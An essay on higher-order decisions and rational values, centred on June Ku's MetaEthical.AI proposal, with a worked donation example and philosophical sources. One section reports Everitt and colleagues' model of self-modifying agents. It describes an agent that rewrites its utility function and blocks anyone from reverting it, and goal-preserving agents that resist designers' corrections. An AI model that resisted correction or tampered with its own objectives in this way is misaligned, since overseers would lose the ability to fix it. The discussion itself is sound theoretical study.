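# Deciding what to value: higher-order decision criteria and the definition of rational values

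## What does it mean to decide what to value?

A higher-order decision is about what to value or how to decide, while a first-order decision is about what to do. Choosing one charity over another is a first-order decision. If a donor asks whether she cares about the right things when she gives, and comes to care about something different as a result, she makes a higher-order decision. Philosophers and economists wrote about higher-order attitudes in the 1970s, mostly in work on free will and preference theory. The topic also matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse.

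In 2019, June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, first published MetaEthical.AI, a formal proposal about which values a very capable AI system should serve. Higher-order decisions are central to the proposal. People's present values are a poor target, since most people can name something about their own values that they would like to correct. Ku therefore wants the system to serve an idealised version of human values, based on each person's own standards. A person's rational values, in her sense, are roughly the ones that the person would reach by satisfying those standards better.

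### Utility functions and decision algorithms

A utility function ranks outcomes by number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. Economists often infer these numbers from behaviour. In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) described how an economist who sees you choose x and reject y says you prefer x, and your utility is then just a number that is higher for x than for y. On that reading, anyone whose choices are consistent maximises utility, whether egoist or saint. Here the term has a wider meaning, covering whatever an agent values, including things the agent's choices don't show.

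A utility function alone doesn't determine what an agent will choose. The agent also needs beliefs, because the value of an act depends on what it would bring about, and a rule for choosing based on its beliefs and values. A decision algorithm is a model of an agent that consists of beliefs, values, and rules that turn inputs into decisions. In the discussion under her first post, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku explained that such an algorithm describes a brain in terms of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences instead of physical states.

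Many possible descriptions fit any brain, so Ku needs a way to choose among them. She assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the brain, so her theory defines the right description but doesn't offer a practical method for finding it. Her later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), lists the conditions that the algorithm describing the brain should meet. It should track the brain, so that translating a brain state into beliefs and decisions and then running the algorithm forward gives the same result as letting the brain run forward and then translating. It should also be far shorter than a list of every physical transition in the brain. Finally, it should interpret the brain as being as reasonable as the facts permit, with coherent probabilities and with decisions that serve its utility functions given its beliefs.

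Ku uses the plural "functions" deliberately. Her conditions mention a first-order and a higher-order utility function, so that a single model covers both how a person decides what to do and how they decide, in the words of her first post, "what to value or even how to decide".

Ku stated the distinction most briefly in reply to a reader of the Berkeley summary, who had asked how anyone could measure whether a utility function served a person's values better. She answered that the optimal decisions she had in mind are those that maximise higher-order utility, and that they are about "what to value or how to decide rather than about what to do". Another comment in the thread defined higher-order outputs as "outputs about outputs" and higher-order utility as "utility about utility".

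The gloss is the commenter's, not Ku's, and only half of it fits well. Higher-order utility is utility about utility, since it ranks possible utility functions (and possible ways of deciding). "Outputs about outputs" is less accurate, because when a person decides to care more about strangers, her decision is about her values, which are a component of her decision algorithm, and it affects her later choices only through those values. The same commenter asked what the utility consists in, suggesting happiness, money or the minimisation of prediction error. Ku replied that her theory describes how an AI system can identify someone's higher-order utility functions, without assuming what they are in humans. This position is consistent but leaves the idea rather abstract, so a numerical example helps.

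### Ana's hundred dollars

Ana has $100 to give away. That would treat one patient at a clinic near her home, or three at a distant clinic where treatment costs less.

Her present values, V1, assign 8 to each nearby patient treated and 2 to each distant one. The near clinic is worth 1 × 8 = 8 to her and the distant clinic 3 × 2 = 6, so her first-order decision is to give to the near clinic. She has made no mistake, because her arithmetic is right, her beliefs about the clinics are true, and the choice serves her values.

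But Ana also has views about how she ought to value things. She thinks that a patient should not count for less because of where the patient lives. She is also wary of remaking herself, and would sooner keep the values she has unless there is a reason to change them. Each of these is a higher-order criterion, that is, a standard by which an agent judges its own values or its own way of deciding. The two criteria pull against each other, so Ana needs some way to trade them off, and a higher-order utility does that job. It is a numerical ranking of possible values or decision methods by how well they meet the higher-order criteria. Write *n* for the weight on a near patient and *d* for the weight on a distant one. Ana's higher-order utility is

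H(*n*, *d*) = −|*n* − *d*| − ½ (|*n* − 8| + |*d* − 2|).

The first term is minus the gap between the two weights. The second is minus half the total change from her present weights of 8 and 2. All the scores are zero or below, and higher is better.

Ana now considers revised values, V2, which assign 8 to every patient, near or distant. V1 has a gap of 6 and involves no change, so it scores −6. V2 has no gap but involves a change of 6, which counts at half weight, so it scores −3. Her higher-order decision is to adopt V2.

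| | V1 (present) | V2 (revised) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a near patient | 8 | 8 |
| Weight on a distant patient | 2 | 8 |
| Worth of giving to the near clinic | 8 | 8 |
| Worth of giving to the distant clinic | 6 | 24 |
| Clinic that wins | near | distant |
| Gap between the weights | 6 | 0 |
| Total change from present weights | 0 | 6 |
| Higher-order utility | −6 | −3 |

H does not include the number of patients the $100 would treat. Ana could work out that V2 beats V1 before hearing of either clinic. V2 would send her money abroad, but that is a consequence of the higher-order decision, not a reason for it.

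A change of values is also different from a change of mind about the facts. Suppose Ana learns that the distant clinic could treat five patients with her $100. Even by V1, that clinic is now worth 5 × 2 = 10, which beats the near clinic's 8, so she switches her donation without revising her values. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a terminal utility function, which describes an agent's ultimate values, from a proximal one, which describes preferences over particular states of the world or actions. Ana's weights on patients are terminal, while her ranking of the two clinics is proximal. News about costs changes only the ranking. The post also distinguishes an agent's initial terminal utility function from a modified one, which correspond to V1 and V2.

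Ana compares only two candidates, and considering more would make the answer less clear. Weights of 5 and 5 also score −3, as do 2 and 2, because any equal pair between 2 and 8 closes the gap with the same total change. Her criteria therefore favour equal weights without fixing how high they should be. This doesn't affect her decision about the $100, since with equal weights the distant clinic always wins by three to one. It would matter if she were choosing between patients and, say, a holiday.

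The decision also depends on the ½ in the formula, which is the weight given to change. If that weight were 1, V1 and V2 would tie at −6, and if it were higher, Ana would keep V1. So a person may do best to keep her values according to all her criteria taken together, even if those values look lopsided by some of them.

### Wants about wants

The idea that people have attitudes towards their own attitudes is much older than Ku's proposal. Its best-known modern statement is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt began with first-order desires, which are desires to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Ted Sider's course handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as a desire that a particular desire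 be one's will.

A person can have a second-order desire without the corresponding second-order volition. An actor preparing to play a gambler may want to feel the desire to gamble, so that he can get the part right, without wanting that desire to move him to act.

Frankfurt illustrated the distinction with two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug and takes it, even though he wants the craving not to be what moves him. That want is a second-order volition. The other addict is a wanton, Frankfurt's word for a creature with no second-order volitions. He also craves the drug and takes it. He may have other desires that conflict with the craving, and he may reason perfectly well about how to get the next dose, but he has no preference about which of his desires moves him to act. Frankfurt thought that this lack of preference distinguishes wantons from persons.

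Both addicts behave the same way, so an observer who built a utility function from their behaviour alone would give both the same one. The wanton has only a first-order utility function and no standards for valuing, so it makes no sense to ask what he would value if he satisfied those standards better. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition, though it isn't yet clear whether that is the right kind of standard.

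Frankfurt's own interest was freedom. A person with free will, he proposed, is "free to want what he wants to want", in a phrase that Sider quotes. Eleonore Stump's *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988) spells out what this requires. The agent must have second-order volitions; her first-order volitions must not clash with them; and she must have her first-order volitions because of her second-order ones, so that if she had wanted a different will she would have had a different will. The requirement about causes is the one that carries over most directly to Ana. If a blow to the head left her with weights of 8 and 8, her values would meet her standards much better than before, and yet she would not have decided anything. (Critics have long complained that the second level then needs a third to back it, and so on upwards, a difficulty that Ku's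 criteria face as well.)

Three years after Frankfurt's paper, the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey gave the hierarchy a notation in "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). Ordinary preference theory compares states of the world. A ≻ B means "A is better than B", and philosophers usually represent A and B by sentences or propositions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jeffrey used a connective, "pref". Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains that it belongs to the same grammatical category as the logician C. I. Lewis's symbol for strict implication. It joins two sentences into a new sentence, which can itself stand on either side of another "pref", so the notation can express preferences of any order.

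Let N be the sentence "Ana's $100 goes to the near clinic" and D the sentence "Ana's $100 goes to the distant clinic". Before she changes anything, and with V1 and V2 as the only values open to her, Ana's position comes out in Jeffrey's notation as:

N pref D

(D pref N) pref (N pref D)

The top line is about clinics, and the line below it is about Ana, who would prefer to be someone who prefers the distant clinic. The two lines are consistent, because a contradiction would require both "N pref D" and "D pref N" on the same level. Notation with only one level makes it easy to mistake Ana's situation for that contradiction. The unwilling addict has the same pattern, with "takes the drug" in place of N and "abstains" in place of D.

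The notation is coarser than Ana's formula, however. "N pref D" is true of her whenever the weight on a near patient is more than three times the weight on a distant one, so it holds for weights of 8 and 2 and also for weights of 8 and 1. Her higher-order utility is different in the two cases (−6 and −7.5), but a preference between "N pref D" and "D pref N" cannot express that difference. Ranking whole systems of values requires something more detailed than a single comparison on each side of "pref".

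Sen came to a similar structure from economics. He objected to the assumption that a single preference ordering can represent a person's interests, her idea of her own welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices. He wrote that a person who had no use for such distinctions might be consistent but would have to be "a bit of a fool". John Harsanyi had earlier given each person two orderings, a personal one and an ethical one. According to the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen pointed out that this gives no basis for choosing when the two orderings conflict. His remedy was to rank the orderings themselves: "We need to consider rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments." Ana, for example, might rank V2 first, V1 second and pure selfishness last.

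These metarankings, as the abstract of *Rational Fools* calls them, are the closest of the older ideas to Ku's higher-order utility because they rank entire orderings rather than single desires. But Sen wanted them to express moral judgments, whereas a higher-order criterion can be of any kind, and Ana's reluctance to remake herself is hardly a moral principle. Sen's structure also records what a person thinks of her values without including a step at which she changes them, so she can rank V2 highest and still live by V1.

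### Desires, criteria and decisions

A person can have a second-order desire, have a criterion for values, and decide by that criterion, and each of these can occur without the others. Saying that Ana "wants to be more impartial" doesn't distinguish between them.

Stump imagines Verkhovensky, a character in Dostoyevsky's *The Possessed*, with two conflicting second-order desires. He wants to desire gambling because it would make his friends like him, and he wants not to desire it because getting rid of the desire would win Mrs. Stavrogin's admiration. Both are second-order desires in Frankfurt's sense, but neither is a standard for which desires are worth having, since he has each only as a means to someone's approval. To settle the conflict without simply letting the stronger desire win, he needs something that ranks the options.

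A criterion does rank them, and it covers cases that no particular desire was about. Suppose Ana instead had only a second-order desire to favour the distant clinic. Weights of 1 on a near patient and 9 on a distant one would satisfy that desire, since the distant clinic would win by 27 to 1. By her criteria, those weights have a gap of 8 and a total change of 14, for a score of −15, far worse than the −6 of the values she started with. Her criteria reward even treatment and penalise change. They recommend a shift towards distant patients because she starts out favouring near ones, and they would recommend the opposite if she had begun by neglecting her neighbours.

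A person can also have a criterion without ever having put it into words, and nobody consciously represents H. Ku refers to "the standards we implicitly appeal to when reflecting", and says that conscious desires matter little on her view unless those standards endorse them. In Stump's revision of Frankfurt, a second-order volition always results from some reasoning about one's first-order desires, but the reasoning may be hasty, invalid or unconscious. This brings Frankfurt's hierarchy closer to Ku's because it gives the higher-order attitude a ground, though Stump does not require that ground to be a standard the agent would apply to other cases too. Because criteria can be implicit, V2 scores −3 by Ana's criteria even if she has never thought about the matter, just as an argument can be invalid by a person's own standards before she notices.

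Deciding what to value takes more than judging which values best meet one's criteria. In Frankfurt's usage, an unwilling addict who gives in and a reformed addict who has stopped both have a second-order volition against the drug. Stump finds this ambiguous and reserves "volition" for the reformed addict, whose second-order desire changed what moves him. The unwilling addict has only a second-order desire. Similarly, suppose Ana works out and accepts that V2 meets her criteria better, but next month she feels the same pull towards the near clinic and follows it. She has made a judgment about her values but has not yet made a higher-order decision. That decision consists in V2 replacing her current values because it scored better on her criteria.

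People are probably in the halfway position most of the time. This makes it hard to learn their rational values by watching which values they end up with, which is why Ku defines rational values by what an agent *would* reach.

### What to value and how to decide

When Ana moves from V1 to V2, she is deciding what to value. The other half of Ku's phrase is "how to decide", and the standard example of that is risk.

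Suppose the near clinic offers Ana two uses for her $100. One treats one patient for certain. The other is an experimental programme with an equal chance of treating three patients or none. Treating a near patient is worth 8 to her under both V1 and V2, so whichever she holds, her choice depends on her rule for handling uncertainty. One common rule is to take the option with the highest average value. The sure treatment averages 8 and the programme averages ½ × 24 = 12, so she would choose the programme. A more cautious rule is to take the option with the best worst case. That is 8 for the sure treatment and 0 for the programme, so she would choose the sure treatment.

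If Ana moves from the averaging rule to the cautious one, she changes the part of her decision algorithm that turns beliefs and values into a choice. Her beliefs about the clinic and the value she places on each patient stay the same. She can use a criterion to make this change, just as she did with her weights. For instance, she might hold that people who give away small sums should not use a rule under which their money could achieve nothing. A higher-order utility can rank decision methods by that standard.

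The boundary between the two halves is less firm than the example suggests. A theorist could describe the cautious Ana as always going by averages, with no special rule for risk. Suppose one treated patient is worth 8 to her, but three are worth only 14 together because each further patient adds less. The programme then averages ½ × 14 = 7, so she picks the sure treatment, which is worth 8. This description makes her caution part of what she values, and it fits her choice between the two programmes equally well. A choice without risk can distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose she can either have three near patients treated for certain or get something else that she values at 20. She takes the patients if each is worth 8 to her, for a total of 24, but takes the other thing if the three together are worth 14.

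## Is choosing one's values just another choice of action?

The commenter who asked Ku what higher-order utility consists in also argued more broadly, in the thread under *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, that meta-values and meta-utility functions are still values and utility functions. If that is right, Ana chooses between V1 and V2 much as she chooses between the clinics, by ranking her options and taking the best. A decision theorist could add Ana's views about her own values to the list of things she cares about, and would not need a second kind of decision.

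### One function for both decisions

We can easily carry out the reduction by scoring each of Ana's options as the worth of the result by V1 plus *k* times the higher-order utility of the values she would then hold. The constant *k* is the exchange rate between worth by V1 and higher-order utility. If Ana keeps V1, she gives to the near clinic, which is worth 8 by V1, and holds values that score −6, for a total of 8 − 6*k*. If she adopts V2, she gives to the distant clinic, which is worth 6 by V1, and holds values that score −3, for a total of 6 − 3*k*. The second total is larger when *k* is more than 2/3. With *k* = 1, the totals are 2 and 3, so she changes her values.

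So the commenter is right about the form of the decision. But this is a weak result, because anyone who ranks a finite list of options consistently can attach numbers to them. The reduction also doesn't remove higher-order utility. To write down 8 − 6*k*, a theorist must already know how V1 scores by Ana's criteria and then add a constant that does not come from those criteria.

With that constant, Ana's choice of values can depend on what she is offered for keeping them. At *k* = 1, adopting V2 scores only 1 more than keeping V1. If a relative offers her something worth 2 by V1 on condition that she stays partial to her neighbours, keeping V1 scores 4 against 3, so she keeps it. Her choice also depends on her budget. Suppose she has $1,000 to give, so that the near clinic is worth 80 by V1 and the distant one 60. Keeping V1 then scores 80 − 6*k* and adopting V2 scores 60 − 3*k*, so she changes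 only if *k* is more than about 6.7. At *k* = 1 she would revise her values if she had $100 and keep them if she had $1,000, even though her criteria don't depend on how much she has to give.

A defender of the single function could count the higher-order utility again for every $100, which brings the threshold back to 2/3. Bad values may matter more in someone with more money to spend on them, but that is a further claim about what Ana cares about, and neither of her criteria implies it.

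There is another oddity, which shows up when the values she holds and the clinic she pays vary separately:

| | Pays the near clinic | Pays the distant clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Holds V1 | 8 − 6*k* | 6 − 6*k* |
| Holds V2 | 8 − 3*k* | 6 − 3*k* |

The near clinic is ahead by 2 in each row, whatever *k* is. Ana's opinion of her values therefore doesn't affect which clinic she should pay, as long as paying doesn't change those values. Her opinion matters only when she compares the rows.

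This agrees with one position on how second-order preferences bear on instrumental rationality, the choice of good means to one's ends. On that position, a preference about one's preferences counts for or against an action only if the action would change or maintain a first-order preference. Ana's wish to be impartial might be a reason to spend a month at the distant clinic, in the hope of coming to care more about the patients there. It would not be a reason to send them $100 today while she still cares four times as much about her neighbours.

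Two rival views give second-order preferences more power. On one, they override the first-order preferences they conflict with, and on the other, they add some weight to whichever first-order preference the person would like to have. Both views have trouble with someone like Verkhovensky, whose wish to want to gamble is only a wish to please his friends. A want doesn't gain authority just because it is about another want. It seems better to put such wishes in one ordering with the person's other preferences, as the table does for Ana.

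For any positive *k*, however, the single function ranks the lower-left cell of the table highest, where Ana holds V2 and pays the near clinic. She could get there by sending the money to the near clinic first and becoming impartial afterwards. She would then be treating good values as a pleasant thing to own while still using V1 to judge what happens in the world. The single function represents Ana before the change, when she is deciding what a better set of values is worth to her. It leaves out what adopting V2 would involve, because if she really held V2, she would value the distant clinic at 24 and regard the gift to the near one as a loss of 16.

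Economists have begun to model attitudes of this sort. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, proposes axioms for an agent who likes a preference if she likes behaving as though she had it. She prefers "preferring x to y" to the reverse if she values willingly giving up y for x more than giving up x for y. The axioms identify an ideal preference over outcomes and a rule that picks a reference option from each menu for assessing the act of choosing. The theory concerns the value of conduct, so it suits the commenter's view well. For example, someone may enjoy being a person who turns down dessert without ever asking whether dessert is worth wanting.

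### When present values judge the change

Now suppose *k* is zero, so Ana judges everything by V1. By that measure, adopting V2 leads to a result worth 6 and keeping V1 leads to one worth 8. If she treats a change of values as an ordinary action, she should keep V1.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions work towards it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for some kinds of agent and fails for others.

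In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and selects its utility function for the next step. In a parallel version, it selects its next policy, a complete rule for acting, instead of a utility function. The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1 and is multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so later steps count for less. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers, since the agent can make any modification to itself at any time.

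Everitt and colleagues then define three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function that it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if modifying itself would not affect them. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and predicts correctly how its modified self would act. Applied to Ana, the definitions give these numbers:

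| Kind of agent | Values used to judge the future | Keeping V1 | Adopting V2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those held at the time | 8 | 24 | Adopts V2 |
| Ignorant | Present ones | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present ones | 8 | 6 | Keeps V1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives 1 to everything, which brings its total to 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. It sets its utility permanently to 1, and its only remaining task is to stop anyone from changing the function back. A hedonistic Ana adopts V2, the change her criteria favour, but only because the numbers in V2 are bigger. She would like weights of 8 and 80 even more, since they make the distant clinic worth 240, although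 those weights score −111 by her criteria.

The ignorant agent expects the same value whether it modifies itself or not, so it has no reason to avoid modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. An ignorant Ana might adopt V2 on a coin toss, expecting to keep paying the near clinic, and end up paying the distant one.

The realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. If it plays chess, it leaves its utility function alone, because a later self that was content with any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that when the agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it chooses also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that an optimal policy without self-modification exists. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, so breaking ties at random does no harm. The agent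 may still rewrite itself in ways that leave its behaviour essentially as good, for instance to save computing time.

The theorem rests on two assumptions, so it does not prove that rational agents never revise their values. The first is that the agent's utility function cannot take modifications into account, so the agent has no preference about which utility function it has. Ana's case breaks this assumption. An agent that satisfies it is something like Frankfurt's wanton, which has wants but no standards for them. The second is that the agent believes its observations do not depend on how it has modified itself, so it does not expect anyone to reward or punish it for its values.

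Everitt and colleagues point out that goal preservation also has drawbacks. If the designers got the original utility function wrong and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Ana would have the same problem if she were a realistic agent with nothing but V1. She could not even register her view that distance shouldn't matter, because V1 contains only weights on patients.

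The hedonistic agent judges a change of values by its new values, and the realistic agent judges it by its old ones. Ana ranked V2 above V1 by her criteria, without using either set of values. We learn little about which set is better if we use one of them to judge.

### Bribes and demons

The assumption that nobody rewards an agent for its values often fails among people. Suppose a foundation offers Ana something worth 5 by V1 if she adopts V2, and can check whether she has. Adopting V2 is now worth 6 + 5 = 11 by V1, against 8 for keeping V1, so Ana should take the offer even if she cares only about V1. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses such cases, in which a person's preferences, beliefs or intentions affect how other people treat her.

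So a person can have an excellent reason to change her values without any evidence that the new ones are better. If the foundation had instead paid her to adopt weights of 1 on near patients and 9 on distant ones, she would still have paid the distant clinic and collected the 5, for the same total of 11, even though those weights score −15 by her criteria.

Philosophers call the foundation's offer a reason of the wrong kind. *Reasons Wrong and Right* (Sharadin, 2015) gives the example of a person who is generous and who will also pay you to admire her. Both facts are reasons to admire her, but only her generosity seems to be the right kind of reason.

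The problem arose in the theory of value, where, on one long-standing account, a thing's value consists in there being reasons to desire it, admire it or have some other positive attitude towards it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, examine a counterexample from Roger Crisp, in which an evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. You have a very good reason to prefer the mud, but it is still worthless. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson gave a more everyday example, in which a rich and touchy friend will stop being generous if he suspects you of envy. This is a reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions less enviable.

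Derek Parfit distinguished object-given reasons for a desire, which are facts about the thing desired, from state-given reasons, which are facts about having the desire. This distinction seems to fit these cases. The demon's threat is a state-given reason, since the pain depends on whether you have the preference and not on anything good about mud.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that this doesn't work. One can restate any fact about an attitude as a fact about its object, so the mud has the property that preferring it would save you from pain. Because one might rule out such properties as artificial, they change the story so that the demon demands admiration for himself. His readiness to punish you is a real feature of him and gives you a reason to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable. *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* criticizes the same distinction for a different reason,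 arguing that it cannot account for some right-kind reasons against believing or intending something.

Other philosophers deny that wrong-kind reasons for attitudes exist. Parfit and Allan Gibbard hold that the demon gives you a reason to *want* to prefer the mud, or to try to make yourself prefer it, but no reason to prefer it. Parfit imagines knowing that he will be tortured tomorrow. He might be better off if he wanted to be tortured, since he could then look forward to the day, but the desire would still be irrational. Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, set out a prominent argument for this view. If something is a reason for a response, it must be possible to respond that way *for* that reason. Nobody can admire a demon for the reason that he will otherwise torture them, although they can visit a hypnotist for that reason.

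Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are not persuaded. They don't see why good effects should give us reasons for actions but not for attitudes. The demon rewards the preference itself, not wanting or trying to have it. They also think the sceptics have only moved the problem, because the sceptics must now explain what makes a consideration a reason for wanting an attitude instead of a reason for having it. Persson suggests on the sceptics' behalf that a reason counts in favour of whatever response it directly justifies as the outcome of reasoning. Gertken and Kiesewetter reply that if anyone must give such an explanation, believers in wrong-kind reasons must give one too. They also report that no proposed way of drawing the distinction is widely accepted.

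The sceptics' view fits Ana's bribe rather well. The foundation's offer is a reason for her to do things that would lead her to hold V2, such as spending that month at the distant clinic. Once there, she might come to care equally about all patients because she sees that they suffer in the same way. The money could not be her ground for caring equally. But both sides agree that the payment has no bearing on the merit of V2, which is the point that matters for Ku. They disagree about whether to call the payment a reason for holding V2.

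Ku can't define higher-order criteria as right-kind reasons for values and leave the rest to this literature, at least if Parfit's distinction marks the boundary between right-kind and wrong-kind reasons. Ana's criteria include her reluctance to remake herself. That reluctance concerns the state of holding V2 and has nothing to do with patients, so it is as state-given as the bribe. Yet it belongs to her standards for having values, and without it her criteria would rank all equal weights the same, including zero for everyone.

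### Ends chosen for the sake of having an end

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, a revision of a 1994 article, argues that people can rationally choose even their ultimate ends, and that ordinary reasoning about means and ends is enough to explain how. His argument counts against the suggestion, from Ana's bribe, that values chosen for the sake of something else are always suspect. If he is right, choosing values is more like choosing actions than the demon cases imply.

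Schmidtz starts with a man who wants to run two miles. Running is a final end if he does it for its own sake, an instrumental end if he does it for his health, and a constitutive end if it is his way of getting exercise. Schmidtz adds a fourth kind, the maieutic end (from the Greek for midwifery), which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. Kate, a teenager, has no idea what to do with her life, but she wants a career. Having a career is a maieutic end for her, and she achieves it by settling on surgery, which she comes to pursue for its own sake.

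Schmidtz argues that surgery need not be a means to having a career even if Kate chose it in order to have one, because a person's reason for choosing an end can differ from her later reason for pursuing it. He may have cultivated a love of writing partly because writers do well in universities, but it doesn't follow that he writes for the sake of his job, or that he would lose interest on retiring. If Kate operates only for prestige and stops caring about it, she loses her grounds for being a surgeon. But her reasons for being a surgeon survive the loss of her teenage aim of settling on a career, which disappears as soon as she settles on one.

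Kate might have a broader aim that lasts her whole life, finding things to live for, and then everything she does could be a means to that. Schmidtz replies that if her devotion to her husband were a means of having someone to live for, she should give it up after his death and look for a replacement. She can't, because she came to live for him in particular.

Kate can't use an aim of this kind to pick a career, since any career would satisfy it. Schmidtz suggests she look for an end that gives her a sense of doing something important, draws on what she is good at, and is difficult without being overwhelming. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find it intolerable, so it will never give her a sense of competence. A drug habit is a poor end because it weakens the addict's capacity to pursue goals and to care about them. Even satisfaction is an unreliable guide, since a chess grandmaster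 may be content with chess because his devotion to it has withered his capacity to care about anything else.

None of this amounts to a procedure. If the considerations don't settle the choice, Kate does best to pick something and grow into it. Ana is in a similar position with her equal weights, since her criteria don't determine how high they should be.

In the most ambitious version of Schmidtz's model, a person doesn't have to take any end as given. Kate's final ends justify her means to them. Choosing those final ends serves her aim of finding something to live for, and having something to live for helps her survive. Survival begins as a biological instinct and, once she has things to live for, becomes a means to them. This chain of reasons is circular, but Schmidtz says the circle isn't vicious, because each link is an empirical claim. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* draws on Aristotle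 for a different account, in which a person fills in a vague end in whatever way best fits all her other ends. She can therefore deliberate about an end without finding a further purpose for it.

Schmidtz makes it harder to dismiss the bribe. A person who took the foundation's money might come to hold V2 for its own sake, just as he came to love writing. His distinction between choosing an end and pursuing it would apply to her, and his own example also involves a salary. So choosing a value as a means doesn't show that she chose it badly, or that no standard for values was involved.

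Kate differs from the bribed Ana in her further end, which is an end about ends. She can use it to compare surgery with jazz guitar, or with a career nobody has suggested to her yet, by asking how much each would give her to live for. Ana can use the foundation's payment only to compare having the money with not having it, and the payment matters to her only because of V1, the set of values she is supposed to be reviewing. Schmidtz makes a related point about *Homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of economic models, who deliberates about how to reach the ends theorists have stipulated but never wonders whether they are worth having.

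### What counts as a higher-order criterion

The two kinds of decision are distinct, then, only if a higher-order criterion ranks possible values or ways of deciding, and its ranking does not simply repeat how good the consequences are by the first-order values under review. Ana's formula meets this condition. It uses her present weights of 8 and 2 only to measure how far she would have to move from them, not to score what happens at the clinics. The foundation's payment reverses the comparison by V1 but does not change her higher-order utilities. Kate's standard also meets the condition, even though it concerns the effects of having an end. If hospitals offered new surgeons a bonus, the bonus would not make surgery give her more to live for.

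The condition restricts a criterion's role but not its content. Imagine someone whose settled standard for values is that they should pay well. For him, the foundation's offer does count in favour of V2, and it would also count in favour of weights of 1 and 9 if the foundation preferred those. Ku's theory starts from the criteria people actually have, so she would have to accept the awkward conclusion that his rational values are the ones that pay well. She could hope that few people are like this, but her definition doesn't exclude them.

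The condition also allows Ana to care about what her neighbours would lose. If she thinks that good values should not lead a person to abandon those nearby, she should include that in her formula as another criterion with its own weight. But she may not add the value V1 assigns to the donation to the score, as the single function did. Ku's model of a brain likewise has two utility functions with separate roles.

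Keeping the jobs separate also explains how someone can judge other values to be better and still decline to adopt them. Changing one's values usually takes ordinary actions, which can be burdensome. Ana might conclude that V2 is better by her criteria but that a month at the distant clinic would be too great a burden. Her refusal to go is a first-order decision, and it may be sensible. It doesn't alter the ranking of V1 and V2, so on Ku's account her rational values could still be closer to V2, even if she stays at home and keeps V1 for the rest of her life.

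## How can rational values be computed from higher-order decisions?

Ku's construction starts from a model of Ana's brain, because waiting to see what she ends up caring about would not reveal her rational values if she stayed at home and kept V1 for the rest of her life. An AI system with unlimited computing power would use the model to identify her beliefs, values and higher-order criteria, and then work out how her values could develop from here. It would combine the results, giving most influence to the developments that meet her criteria without distortion. Finally, it would translate her values into facts about the world to combine them with other people's.

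### The models at the start

Ku's main function takes two inputs, a model of the world and a set of models of the adult brains in it. All of these are causal Markov models. In a Markov model, the next state (or its probability) depends only on the present state and any input that arrives. Such a model generates a causal model in Judea Pearl's sense, which represents how each variable depends on others and therefore what would happen if someone changed one of them.

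Ku needs a model that covers situations that never occur. A complete record of Ana's life would include her gifts to the near clinic, but if she never visits the distant one, the record would not show how a month there would affect her. A causal model covers that visit even if it never happens. In the discussion under *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku explained that her procedure uses a brain's responses to all possible inputs to find both the decision algorithm and the rational values.

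Ku doesn't try to explain where the models would come from. She imagines an oracle that already has them, and thinks that whole brain emulations (software copies of brains) would probably work too. She calls the project "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a theoretical agent that would learn and act extremely well given unlimited computing power, but no real machine can run it. Researchers use it to define ideal behaviour, and Ku's construction is best read the same way.

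### Finding a decision algorithm in a brain

The physical model of Ana's brain specifies which cells fire and when, but not that a near patient is worth 8 to her. To derive her values from the model, the AI system needs an implementation function, which assigns a decision state (beliefs, values and so on) to each brain state. Ku's condition that the algorithm must track the brain applies to this function and rules out more candidates than one might expect.

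A brain with only three cells, each on or off, would have eight physical states. Someone might propose that four of them amount to leaning towards the near clinic and the other four to leaning towards the distant one. This proposal works only if the four near-leaning states respond alike. If news of a price cut at the distant clinic moves three of them into distant-leaning states but leaves the fourth unchanged, no rule about leanings can predict what this brain will do. The AI system would have to group the states differently or use a finer description.

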